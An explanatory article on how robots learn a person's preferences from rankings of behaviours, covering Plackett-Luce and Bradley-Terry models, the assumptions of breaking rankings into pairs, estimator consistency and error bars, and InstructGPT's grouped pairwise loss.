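# Learning robot behaviour from human rankings, and what breaking rankings into pairs assumes

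## How a robot learns from a ranking

Preference learning from rankings teaches a robot how a particular person wants it to behave. The robot shows several things it might do, the person ranks them from best to worst, and a program uses the ranking to estimate what the person values. The robot then acts on the estimate or shows the person a new set to rank. Researchers have used the method for arm motions, object handovers, gestures and sounds, mostly in tasks where the goal is clear but people differ on how the robot should achieve it. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one person who wants a robot to hand over an item as quickly as possible and another who prefers more cautious motions.

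### Why ask for an order

An engineer normally tells a robot what to aim for by writing a reward function, a rule that gives better behaviours higher numbers. Few people could write one for their own taste, because they would have to decide, for instance, how many seconds of waiting a gentler approach is worth. Bıyık's doctoral thesis on learning from comparisons, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), describes writing a reward function as extremely challenging for complex tasks.

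The usual alternative is demonstration, in which a person steers the robot through the task and a program works out which reward function would explain the motion. This fails when the person cannot steer well, which is common with arms that have many joints. It can also fail when the person steers well, because people do not always demonstrate what they want. Bıyık cites evidence that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

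Ranking takes no skill at programming or steering, since the person only watches and says what they prefer, but it may not be easier. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, had 72 people teach a program to land a simulated spacecraft. Choosing the better of two videos took them longer than flying the craft themselves, and they were less confident in the result. But that craft had four controls, and a robot arm is much harder to drive. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that users of a real arm struggled to steer it and preferred a system that added comparison questions to their demonstrations. They did not rate that system as significantly easier to use, though (p = 0.297). Several complained that the robot needed about 45 seconds to produce each question, and one found the options hard to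 tell apart. The better argument for ranking is that people who cannot demonstrate at all can still do it.

### Three ways of handing over a cup

Suppose a robot can hand someone a cup in three ways. The quick handover stops at waist height. The high handover moves at medium speed and stops at shoulder height. The slow handover stops at chest height.

Each of these is a *behaviour*, or trajectory, meaning one complete thing the robot might do. The full list of joint positions and motor commands in a behaviour is far too long to learn from directly, so researchers describe the behaviour with a few numbers, called *features*. Two features are enough here, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

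| Handover | Speed | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0 |
| High | 1 | 2 |
| Slow | 0 | 1 |

The reward function turns these features into one number. Nearly all the work on rankings assumes that it does so by a weighted sum:

$$R(\xi) = \omega^\top \Phi(\xi) = \omega_1 \cdot \text{speed} + \omega_2 \cdot \text{height}$$

Here $\xi$ is a behaviour, $\Phi(\xi)$ is its list of features, and $\omega$ is the list of *preference weights*, which differ from person to person. Someone with weights (1, 0) cares only about speed and gives the three handovers rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Someone with weights (0, 1) cares only about height and gives them 0, 2 and 1. The robot knows the features but has to learn the weights.

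A weighted sum cannot express a preference for medium speed over both fast and slow unless someone adds a feature for it. Bıyık ran into this problem with a robot that played a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, to which users had given different scores. With a weighted sum, the best shot was always near a corner of the area the robot could reach, whatever the user preferred. A more flexible reward function, trained on the same number of questions (15), predicted users' choices significantly better. Dennler and colleagues defend the weighted sum by arguing that its features can be as complex as one likes and can include features a program has learned from data. That is fair, but it shifts the difficulty to choosing the features.

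A *ranking query* is a set of $K$ behaviours that the robot asks a person to put in order of preference. With the three handovers, $K$ is 3, and one possible answer is "quick, then high, then slow".

### Other ways to ask

The table compares the main ways the robot could have asked its question and how many possible answers each allows. The last column gives the most information one answer can convey, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

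| Kind of feedback | What the person does | Possible answers | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two handovers | 2 | 1 bit |
| Best of $K$ | Picks a favourite from $K$ | $K$ | 1.6 bits for three |
| Ranking | Puts all $K$ in order | $K!$ | 2.6 bits for three |
| Rating | Gives one handover a label, say from 1 to 5 | number of labels | 2.3 bits for five labels |
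| Demonstration | Steers the arm through a handover | grows with the length of the motion | far more, if the person can steer |

Ratings are attractive because a person can give one after watching a single behaviour, but they require the person to keep a fixed scale in mind. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that such scores shift with mood, while comparisons stay steadier over time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a user study in which eight participants often gave different ratings to behaviours that earned similar scores on the task. These differences don't necessarily mean the ratings were unreliable, since a person may reasonably care about something the task's score leaves out.

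Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), who describe a software library for this kind of learning in *APReL*, add that ratings demand more mental effort than comparisons. Koppol and colleagues found the opposite for the simplest possible rating. People in the spacecraft task judged that giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down took less effort than choosing between two videos. A five-point scale could still be harder than either.

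Robotics papers use the word "ranking" loosely. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes its field as one that learns by presenting trajectories for ranking, yet its robot only asks "A or B?" questions. Koppol and colleagues put rankings and pairwise preferences in one category, "Sorting", but tested it only with pairs. The study in which eight participants gave ratings has "ranking" in its title. None of this is strictly wrong, since a choice between two is a ranking of two, but results about pairs do not automatically carry over to lists of three or six. The studies that matter most here are those in which people ordered at least three behaviours at once.

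### From an order to a probability

People sometimes make mistakes when judging, so the robot has to treat each answer as uncertain evidence of their preferences. To do this, it needs a model of how likely each answer is, given a set of preference weights.

For two options the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Each option gets a positive choice weight, here $e^{R}$, and the chance of picking an option is its choice weight divided by the sum of both:

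$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the person picks A 73% of the time. If it is 2 higher, they pick A 88% of the time. If the rewards are equal, they pick A half the time. These percentages depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a whole list by treating a ranking as repeated choice. The person picks the best of all $K$ behaviours, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and goes on until none is left. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use this model for robot motions. If $\xi_1$ is the behaviour in first place, $\xi_2$ the one in second place and so on, the chance of the whole order is

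$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R(\xi_j)}}$$

Each factor is the probability of one pick. The sum in the denominator shrinks as fewer behaviours remain, and the last factor is always 1 because only one behaviour is left. With two behaviours, only the first factor matters, and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry, as *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) derives step by step. Some interfaces make people rank in the same order. Bıyık describes an online study with a Fetch robot in which users marked their top choice, then their second, and so on.

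The robot starts with a belief $b(\omega)$, a probability for every possible set of weights, and updates it by Bayes' rule once the person has answered:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\omega) \propto P(\text{ranking} \mid \omega)\; b_{\text{old}}(\omega)$$

The update moves probability from weights that made the answer unlikely to weights that made it likely. The sign $\propto$ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

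Instead of using the Plackett-Luce formula, many programs replace the ranking with the pairs it implies and treat each pair as a separate answer. This replacement has its own assumptions.

### One update with numbers

Three candidates are enough to show the arithmetic, though a real robot considers a continuous range of weights, usually by drawing thousands of samples from its belief. The person may like speed, like height, or have no preference, and the robot starts by giving each possibility a probability of one third. The person ranks the options "quick, high, slow".

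The candidate who likes speed has rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the quick, high and slow handovers. The chance of picking the quick handover first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)$, or 0.665. The chance of then picking the high one over the slow one is $e^1/(e^1+e^0)$, or 0.731. The chance of the full ranking is the product, 0.486. The other two rows are calculated the same way.

| Candidate | Weights | Before | Chance of this order | After |
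|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes speed | (1, 0) | 33% | 0.486 | 68% |
| Likes height | (0, 1) | 33% | 0.066 | 9% |
| No preference | (0, 0) | 33% | 0.167 | 23% |

The last column is each chance divided by the sum of all three, 0.719. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel. The robot's average estimate of the weights is now about (0.68, 0.09), and it would choose the quick handover if it had to act.

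The robot would have learned less from a narrower question. If the person had only picked the quick handover over the high one, the probability of "likes speed" would have risen to 54%. If they had picked the quick one as the best of three, it would have risen to 61%. The full ranking also gives the order of the other two handovers. Ranking high above slow fits a liking for speed and a liking for height equally well, so the extra probability comes from "no preference".

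If the robot shows the same three handovers again and the person reverses the order, "no preference" jumps to 52%, with 26% for height and 22% for speed. The model therefore gives much the same result for a person who contradicts themselves as for one who does not care. The calculation also assumes that the two answers are independent once the weights are fixed. Dennler and colleagues state this assumption, and almost every study shares it. If someone remembered their first answer and repeated it out of habit, the robot would become more certain than it should be.

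The size of the weights also affects how reliably a person answers. Someone with weights (2, 0) has the same tastes as someone with (1, 0) but chooses quick over high 88% of the time instead of 73%. So we can't tell from rankings alone whether someone has strong preferences or judges carefully. Researchers set the scale by convention. Tung and colleagues, for example, limit the length of the weight vector to at most 1.

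### How much an order can tell

A person can rank three behaviours in 3! = 6 possible orders. If all six are equally likely, the ranking carries $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of information, the maximum for three behaviours. This maximum rises quickly with the length of the list.

| Behaviours in the list | Possible orders | Ranking, at most | Best of $K$, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
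| 3 | 6 | 2.6 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 4 | 24 | 4.6 bits | 2 bits |
| 6 | 720 | 9.5 bits | 2.6 bits |

Since a pair gives at most one bit, the same figures set a minimum on the number of pairwise questions needed to recover an order. *An information theoretic necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023) proves that any method of sorting $K$ behaviours by pairs needs at least $\log_2 K!$ comparisons in the worst case, or at least 3 for three behaviours and 10 for six.

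These figures are upper limits, and real answers provide much less information. In the worked example, the ranking reduced the robot's uncertainty about the three candidates from 1.58 bits to 1.19, a gain of 0.40 bits out of the 2.6 a ranking could in principle carry. The pairwise answer would have gained 0.27 bits. The shortfall is due partly to noise and partly to the robot having only three candidates to choose from.

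Having few features also limits how much information a ranking can carry. If a person scores six handovers by a weighted sum of two features and makes no mistakes, they can produce at most 30 of the 720 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most 4.9 bits. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) shows more generally that the number of possible rankings of $K$ objects in a low-dimensional space grows far more slowly than $K!$. Researchers can get closer to the limit by having the robot pick the behaviours whose order it expects to be most informative.

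### What a longer list costs

The best timings come from *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which asked people to judge how positive words were. Each extra word added about 0.6 seconds when people picked one from the list and about 4.4 seconds when they ranked the whole list. With four words, picking one took 6.5 seconds and ranking them all took 17.3.

They also used simulated judges built from human data to estimate that a program needs 468 questions to reach 75% accuracy with picking and 191 with ranking. Multiplying by the time per question gives about 51 minutes of answering for picking and 55 for ranking, so ranking more than halved the number of questions but saved no time. Plain labelling would take 1,310 questions and about 95 minutes.

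Robot behaviours should shift this balance, though none of these studies measured by how much. A handover may take ten seconds to watch, whereas a word takes an instant to read. Picking the best of six handovers and ranking all six both require a minute of viewing before any decision, so the extra effort of a full ranking seems smaller by comparison. Viewing time also limits how long a list can get. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), where people chose signals for a robot, each question took 27 seconds on average.

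People do not seem to mind the extra work of ranking much. Zintgraf and colleagues gave 50 people one minute with each kind of question about job offers. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions, but only 8 to 10 when they had to sort each new offer into a growing list. Slightly more people said ranking was too much effort than said so of pairwise questions, yet ranking was most often their first choice. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that people liked seeing the new offer next to the old ones. However, one minute is too short to show fatigue.

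Asking only for pairs can tire people too. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study on personalising assistive robots, covering every pair of configurations would have taken 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed, and the paper reports severe fatigue. A short ranking is one compromise between many small questions and a few exhausting ones. Behaviours that look alike are also harder to compare, so Dennler and colleagues have the robot suggest ones that people can easily tell apart.

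## Breaking a ranking into pairs, and what that assumes

Someone who ranks three handovers "quick, high, slow" implies three pairwise preferences: quick over high, quick over slow and high over slow. Statisticians use the term *rank-breaking*, or pairwise reduction, for treating these pairs as separate answers. It allows software written for pairs to accept rankings without any change to the software, but it discards the information that all the pairs came from a single answer.

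The behaviour in first place beats $K-1$ others, the next one beats $K-2$, and so on down the list. A ranking of $K$ behaviours therefore contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 3 pairs for a list of three and 15 for a list of six. If $\xi_i$ stands above $\xi_j$, the Bradley-Terry model gives that pair a probability of $\sigma(R(\xi_i) - R(\xi_j))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Separate answers would have a joint probability equal to the product of these terms. Programs take the negative logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum:

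$$L(\omega) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(R(\xi_i) - R(\xi_j)\big)$$

This is the *pairwise loss* for one ranking. The program sums it over all the rankings and searches for the preference weights that make the total smallest. For the ranking "quick, high, slow", the loss is 0.75 with weights of (1, 0), which favour speed, 2.08 with no preference, and 3.75 with weights that favour height.

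When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each term in the loss depends only on the difference between two behaviours' features. The fit is then a logistic regression on those differences, and the loss has no false minima where a program could get stuck. If the person never contradicts themselves, though, doubling the weights makes every correct pair more probable, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. Programs prevent this by limiting the length of the weight vector or by using a prior that favours moderate weights.

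### Six assumptions

Breaking a ranking into pairs relies on six assumptions about the person and their answers. The ranking format forces the answers to satisfy some of these assumptions, whatever the person is like. Data could show that others are wrong.

| Assumption | Does the format impose it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Within one ranking, yes | Stable cycles across several queries |
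| One fixed reward across queries | No | Answers that drift over a session |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No | Odds between two behaviours that shift with the rest of the list |
| One noise level | No | Some pairs that flip more often than their rewards predict |
| No ties | Yes, if the interface demands a strict order | Frequent ties when the interface allows them |
| Independent errors between pairs | No, it makes them impossible | The absence of cycles in every ranking |

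Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No single ranking can violate it, so a ranking can't show whether the person's preferences are transitive. Cattelan's review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that choices can be systematically intransitive when different aspects of the same objects decide different comparisons. Given three handovers, a person might compare A and B by speed, B and C by height, and A and C by how close the gripper comes to their fingers. Pairwise questions could then produce a cycle in which the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranking all three would force the person to reverse at least one of these preferences, and the program would receive no record of the cycle.

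Over many separate answers, the Bradley-Terry model allows for the occasional cycle as a mistake. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) notes that data generated from the model are often intransitive, particularly when the options are close in value. The model does rule out cycles in the underlying probabilities. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. There are three common versions of the requirement on A and C:

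- *Weak* stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- *Moderate* stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two probabilities.
- *Strong* stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of them.

Bradley-Terry satisfies the strong version and is stricter still, because the odds for A over B and for B over C determine the exact odds for A over C. If the first two are both 2 to 1, the third must be 4 to 1. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) expresses the restriction by counting parameters. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities among $n$ objects, but the model has only $n-1$ free numbers to fit them. Six behaviours have 15 pair probabilities and 5 free numbers, and a reward with two features has only 2 free numbers. No choice of scores can reproduce a cycle in which A is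 usually preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

The assumption of one fixed reward means that the person must want the same thing in the last query as in the first, because the program fits the same preference weights to every ranking. If someone gets used to the robot and comes to like faster handovers, the program will treat the change as noise. A researcher can look for drift by fitting weights to the early rankings and checking how well they predict the later ones. The assumption is much stronger when a program pools rankings from several people, since they must all share one reward.

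Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the odds between two behaviours don't depend on which other behaviours are available. Breaking a ranking into pairs assumes something like this, because it treats "quick over slow" in a ranking of six as the answer the person would have given to those two alone. But it assumes less than the Plackett-Luce model does, because only the probability for each pair has to be right. Suppose someone likes a quick handover and a slow one equally, and the robot adds a second quick handover that looks almost identical. This person might put the slow one first half the time and last the other half, with the two quick ones in either order. Plackett-Luce cannot reproduce this pattern, and its best fit gives each quick handover a choice weight of 1.28 against 1 for the slow one, which suggests a preference the person doesn't have. The pairwise loss gives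 the quick and slow handovers equal scores, because each quick one beats the slow one in half the rankings.

The pairwise loss goes wrong when the rest of the list changes how people see a pair. For example, adding a very fast handover to the list could make the quick one look moderate, and so more attractive than when people compared it with the slow one alone. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of whether two sets of pairwise answers have the same underlying probabilities, which works even if those probabilities violate transitivity. It reports that people's direct comparisons differed from the comparisons implied by their numerical ratings. Researchers could check for list effects by using the same test to compare direct answers with the pairs implied by rankings. The test assumes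 that the answers are independent, so they should take only one pair from each ranking.

Using one noise level assumes that the same difference in reward leads to mistakes equally often for every pair. That may not hold within a list, because people might choose their favourite carefully and then put the middle in almost any order. Equal carelessness everywhere would only shrink all the estimated weights together, but carelessness only in the middle would make the program underestimate how much the middle behaviours differ. Repeating queries would measure how often people contradict themselves, and would reveal this problem if they reversed the middle pairs too often.

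An interface that requires a strict order makes people choose even when they have no preference. Random choices do little harm, since they average out to even odds. But some people may leave the behaviours in the order the screen showed them, and the program will treat that order as a preference. Shuffling the layout turns this bias into noise. Allowing ties would also help, but the pairwise loss has no term for a tie, so the program would need a different model.

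The assumption that pairs are independent, however, can be rejected without an experiment. If people made a separate error on each pair, some of their answers would form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a ranking never contains a cycle.

### One ranking, three probabilities

A small example shows how much this matters. Give behaviours A, B and C choice weights of 4, 2 and 1, which correspond to rewards of about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Under Plackett-Luce, the order A, B, C has a probability of

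$$\frac{4}{4+2+1}\times\frac{2}{2+1} = \frac{8}{21} \approx 0.381$$

The pairwise reduction multiplies three Bradley-Terry probabilities instead, for A over B, A over C and B over C:

$$\frac{4}{4+2}\times\frac{4}{4+1}\times\frac{2}{2+1} = \frac{16}{45} \approx 0.356$$

Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, but three behaviours have only six possible rankings. The other two combinations are cycles: A over B, B over C and C over A, or all three reversed. Each cycle has a probability of 4/45, so the product assigns a total probability of 8/45, or 0.178, to answers that don't correspond to any ranking. If all three behaviours had equal weights, the total would be 0.25.

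One way to repair the product is to exclude the cycles and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The order A, B, C then has a probability of 16/37, or about 0.432.

| Answer | Plackett-Luce | Product of pairs | Product without cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.356 | 0.432 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.216 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.178 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.054 |
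| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.054 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| Either cycle | 0 | 0.178 | 0 |

The repaired version is an old model of how people rank. *On the Babington Smith Class of Models for Rankings* (Joe and Verducci, 1993) traces it to Babington Smith, who proposed a family of ranking models based on paired comparisons in 1950. In these models, a person compares every pair independently, reports the ranking if the results are consistent, and starts again if they contain a cycle. The general version has a separate probability for every pair, and researchers long considered it too hard to compute. Mallows studied simpler versions. Csiszár's *Conditional independence relations and log-linear models for random permutations* (2007) describes the one in which the pair probabilities follow Bradley-Terry, now known as the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model.

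In that model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to the product of the choice weights, with each weight raised to the number of behaviours ranked below its own. For the ranking A, B, C, this product is $4^2 \times 2^1 \times 1^0 = 32$. The products for all six possible rankings add up to 74, so this ranking has probability 32/74.

Starting again after a cycle makes people look more decisive than they are. In separate comparisons, A beats C with odds of 4 to 1. In the rankings left after excluding cycles, the odds are 32 to 5, or 6.4 to 1. The odds rise because excluding cycles removes the same probability, 4/45, from each side, which is a small part of the 36/45 in which A wins but almost half of the 9/45 in which C wins. If people do rank this way, a program that fits the pairs in their rankings will overestimate how strong their preferences are.

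Someone who ranks by repeatedly picking the best remaining option doesn't have this problem. Under Plackett-Luce, A stands above C in three of the six orders, with probabilities 0.381, 0.190 and 0.229. These sum to 0.800, exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for A over C. The other two pairs also match. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, call this property internal consistency. It explains why the pairwise loss can find the right weights despite giving every ranking the wrong probability.

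### Which pairs a program has to use

A *consistent estimator* is a fitting method whose estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows. Consistency here is a property of the method, so an estimator can be consistent even if the user who provides the data makes many mistakes.

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, proved that using all the pairs of a full ranking gives a consistent estimator if people rank according to Plackett-Luce. Their method solves a set of balance equations for the choice weights instead of minimising the pairwise loss. At the true weights, the share of rankings with A above C, times C's weight, equals the share with C above A, times A's weight. In the example, both products are 0.8. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise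 Comparisons*, proved that the pairwise loss also converges when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

A ranking of six gives 15 pairs, including pairs such as A over C, which A over B and B over C already imply. Keeping only neighbouring places would leave 5 pairs, but Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that an estimator that uses only those pairs is not consistent unless all the choice weights are equal.

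The A, B, C example shows why. A and C are neighbours in four of the six orders. A is directly above C with probability 0.190 + 0.229, and C is directly above A with probability 0.095 + 0.057. This gives odds of 2.75 that A ranks above C, but the true odds are 4. When A and C occupy the top two places, the odds are only 2, because C can reach the top two only by doing unusually well. When they occupy the first and last places, the odds are 8. All the cases together give the correct odds of 4, but a program that keeps only neighbours discards the cases where the odds are 8. If it minimises the pairwise loss on neighbours alone, its estimates settle at about 2.9, 1.8 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1. More rankings would reduce the uncertainty in these estimates without correcting them.

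Azari Soufiani and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial rankings of ten options. With all pairs, their method matched the squared error of a standard algorithm that fits the full Plackett-Luce model. With only neighbouring pairs, it did worse. They then used 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, taking the full Plackett-Luce fit to all the data as the correct answer. The full model came closest to that answer, all pairs came next, and neighbouring pairs did not converge. This comparison favours the full model, since its own fit served as the correct answer, but they believe the results changed mainly because Plackett-Luce does not describe people's sushi preferences well. The proof only covers rankings that follow the model.

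*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) shows exactly which selections of pairs are safe. Under Plackett-Luce, a program that compares one place with a lower one must compare it with every lower place and weight those pairs equally. The program can therefore use only the pairs that include the top place, or give those pairs more weight than the pairs comparing second place with lower places.

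Which pairs are safe to use depends on the type of noise. Plackett-Luce is equivalent to adding a random error to each reward, drawn from a lopsided distribution called the Gumbel, and sorting the results. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, Zhao and Xia show that the only safe choice is to use all pairs with equal weight and calculate the pair probabilities from that distribution. Using all pairs equally is therefore the only selection that works under both kinds of noise. This is a good reason to prefer it, because nobody knows the exact shape of people's errors when they judge robot motions.

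### When people give only part of an order

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that weighting all pairs equally can produce an inconsistent estimator. Their warning applies to partial orders, in which the person leaves some behaviours unordered, so it does not contradict the proof by Azari Soufiani and colleagues.

If a robot shows A, B and C and asks only which is worst, an answer of C implies two correct pairs, A over C and B over C. Under Plackett-Luce, C comes last in 61% of answers and A in 10%, so the odds of A over C in the resulting data are 5.8, although the true figure is again 4. Each pair accurately reflects what the person said, but asking only for the worst affects which pairs end up in the data. A and C are paired only when one of them is last, and a strong behaviour like A rarely is.

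Khetan and Oh solve the problem with separators, which are items whose position relative to every other item is known and which have at least one item below them. The program may use only the pairs between a separator and the items below it. In their example with six items, the partial order implies 13 pairs, but only two items are separators, and they supply 6 usable pairs. The other 7 correctly reflect the person's order but would bias the estimate.

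In a full ranking, every behaviour except the last is a separator, so every pair is usable. The proof for full rankings is therefore a special case of Khetan and Oh's rule. Asking for the best of three is also safe, because the favourite is a separator and beats both others. Asking for the best and worst of four is only partly safe. The program can use the three pairs in which the favourite wins, but it should not add the two in which the middle behaviours beat the worst.

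This bias matters most when there is a lot of data. Khetan and Oh note that with a small sample, an inconsistent estimator can have a smaller error than a consistent one because its estimates vary less. A robot that asks one person for a dozen partial orders might therefore do better by keeping every pair, while a researcher who pools thousands of answers should follow the rule.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

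Breaking a ranking into pairs can give a good estimate of the weights but understate its uncertainty. The pairs in a ranking overlap, so three of them carry less information than three separate answers. Suppose a person has no preference among A, B and C. A would beat both B and C a quarter of the time in separate comparisons, but a third of the time in a ranking, where it beats both whenever it comes first. If A ranks above B, it is probably high in the list, which makes it more likely to rank above C too.

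In the handover example, the Plackett-Luce update gave "likes speed" a probability of 68%. An update that multiplies the probabilities of the three pairs gives it 76%, with 4% for "likes height" and 20% for "no preference". The robot is now more confident about what the person's answer means, even though the person has still given only one. The difference grows with each further ranking.

Statisticians usually judge how precise an estimate is from the curvature of the loss, since a sharply curved loss means that small changes in the weights fit the data much worse. This works if the pairs are independent. Han and Xu show that it fails for the pairs of a ranking, because the curvature no longer equals the variance of the loss's slope. The correct variance of the estimate combines the two:

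$$V = H^{-1} J H^{-1}$$

Here $H$ is the average curvature of the loss for one ranking, and $J$ is how much its slope varies from one ranking to the next. If the pairs are independent, $J$ equals $H$ and the formula reduces to the usual $H^{-1}$.

When the person likes all the behaviours about equally, the true variance is $(K+1)/3$ times what the usual formula gives. The table also compares the pairwise loss with a fit of the full Plackett-Luce model, assuming that model is correct.

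| Behaviours ranked | Pairs | Worth as many separate answers | True error bars are wider by | Extra variance compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 15% | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 29% | 6% |
| 6 | 15 | 6.4 | 53% | 10% |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 83% | 14% |

For a list of six, breaking the ranking into pairs makes the estimate only slightly less precise, but counting the pairs separately makes it look far more precise than it is. Zhu and colleagues proved that the full model is at least as precise as the pairwise one in large samples, and Han and Xu found in simulations that the pairwise estimates were only slightly more spread out. The choice between pairs and a loss that keeps the whole list therefore affects the robot's confidence in the estimate more than the estimate itself.

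Much of the small loss in precision is avoidable too. Khetan and Oh suggest dividing the weight of each pair by the number of behaviours ranked below the winner. In a ranking of three, the favourite's two wins each count as half, and the runner-up's single win counts in full. In their simulations, this matched the accuracy of the full model. However, the estimator is no longer safe under bell-curve noise, for which Zhao and Xia require equal weights.

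Speed is a weak reason to use pairs when the lists are short. Khetan and Oh point out that the full Plackett-Luce model is already efficient to fit when people rank everything on the list. Calculating its theoretical error bars takes more computation, because the formula sums over every possible order. Han and Xu put this at 720 times the computation of the pairwise formula for lists of eight. The same count gives 24 times for lists of six and no difference for lists of three.

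Overconfidence is a practical problem for a robot that chooses its own questions. Such robots often pick the question with the highest *information gain*, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty from the answer. A robot that has counted the same evidence more than once may stop asking too soon, or skip questions that would have exposed a mistake.

A program that has to use pairs can correct for this by treating each ranking as the unit of evidence. It can calculate $V$ from the formula above, or refit the weights many times on random samples of whole rankings and see how much they vary. A Bayesian program can give each pair less weight, by a factor of $3/(K+1)$ if the behaviours are about equally liked. That is 0.75 for lists of three and 0.43 for lists of six. Zhu and colleagues likewise proved an error bound for the pairwise loss that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where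 $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of rankings. Splitting each ranking into more pairs does not increase $n$.

### How InstructGPT grouped its pairs

The best-known use of the reduction was in training InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that was a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors helped build it, partly by ranking its responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that they ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

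When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, fitting its training data at the expense of new cases. They explained that each response appears in $K-1$ pairs, so the model could learn from the same response up to eight times in one pass. They switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt together and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on new comparisons improved. Training also took less computation, because the model had to score each response only once. Lambert adds in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the division stops prompts with many responses from dominating the loss.

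Grouping the pairs did not make them independent. The loss was still a sum of Bradley-Terry terms, and the improvement came from how a large neural network learns in a single pass. A robot that learns a handful of preference weights normally fits them until the loss stops falling, so the order in which it processes the pairs does not affect the result.

Dividing by the number of pairs matters if the lists vary in length. A ranking of nine items then counts as much as a ranking of four, even though it can be worth three times as many separate answers. In a Bayesian update, the division would also make a robot too cautious, because it would treat a ranking of six items as one pairwise answer when it is worth about six answers.

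## Early studies of re-ranked arm motions and preferences built from duels

Some early robot studies learned from rankings without fitting a probability to every pair. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) taught a two-armed robot called Baxter to move items at a grocery checkout. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) added household chores on a second robot, the PR2.

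In both studies, the robot plans a set of possible motions, ranks them by its current estimate of the person's preferences, and shows the top few in a simulator. The person watches them in order and clicks the first one that is better than the top-ranked motion, or accepts the top-ranked motion if it is good enough. If every motion shown is bad, the person can move one point of the arm's path. On Baxter, people move the arm by hand, since it becomes easy to move when someone holds its wrist. On the PR2, they drag a marker on a screen.

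### Scoring and correcting a motion

Jain and colleagues use a weighted sum of features with two parts:

$$R(\xi) = \omega_O^\top \Phi_O(\xi) + \omega_E^\top \Phi_E(\xi)$$

The features in $\Phi_O$ describe how the carried object passes other objects. Each object has labels such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, and the robot learns separate weights for each pair of labels, so it can learn to keep liquids away from electronics in general, not just one glass away from one laptop. The 75 features in $\Phi_E$ describe the motion itself: 27 for the arm's posture, 28 for how the object tilts and shakes, and 20 for the object's distance from its surroundings and the goal.

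All the weights start at zero. If the robot proposes $\xi_t$ in round $t$ and the person prefers $\bar{\xi}_t$, the program adds the difference between their features to the weights:

$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \Phi(\bar{\xi}_t) - \Phi(\xi_t)$$

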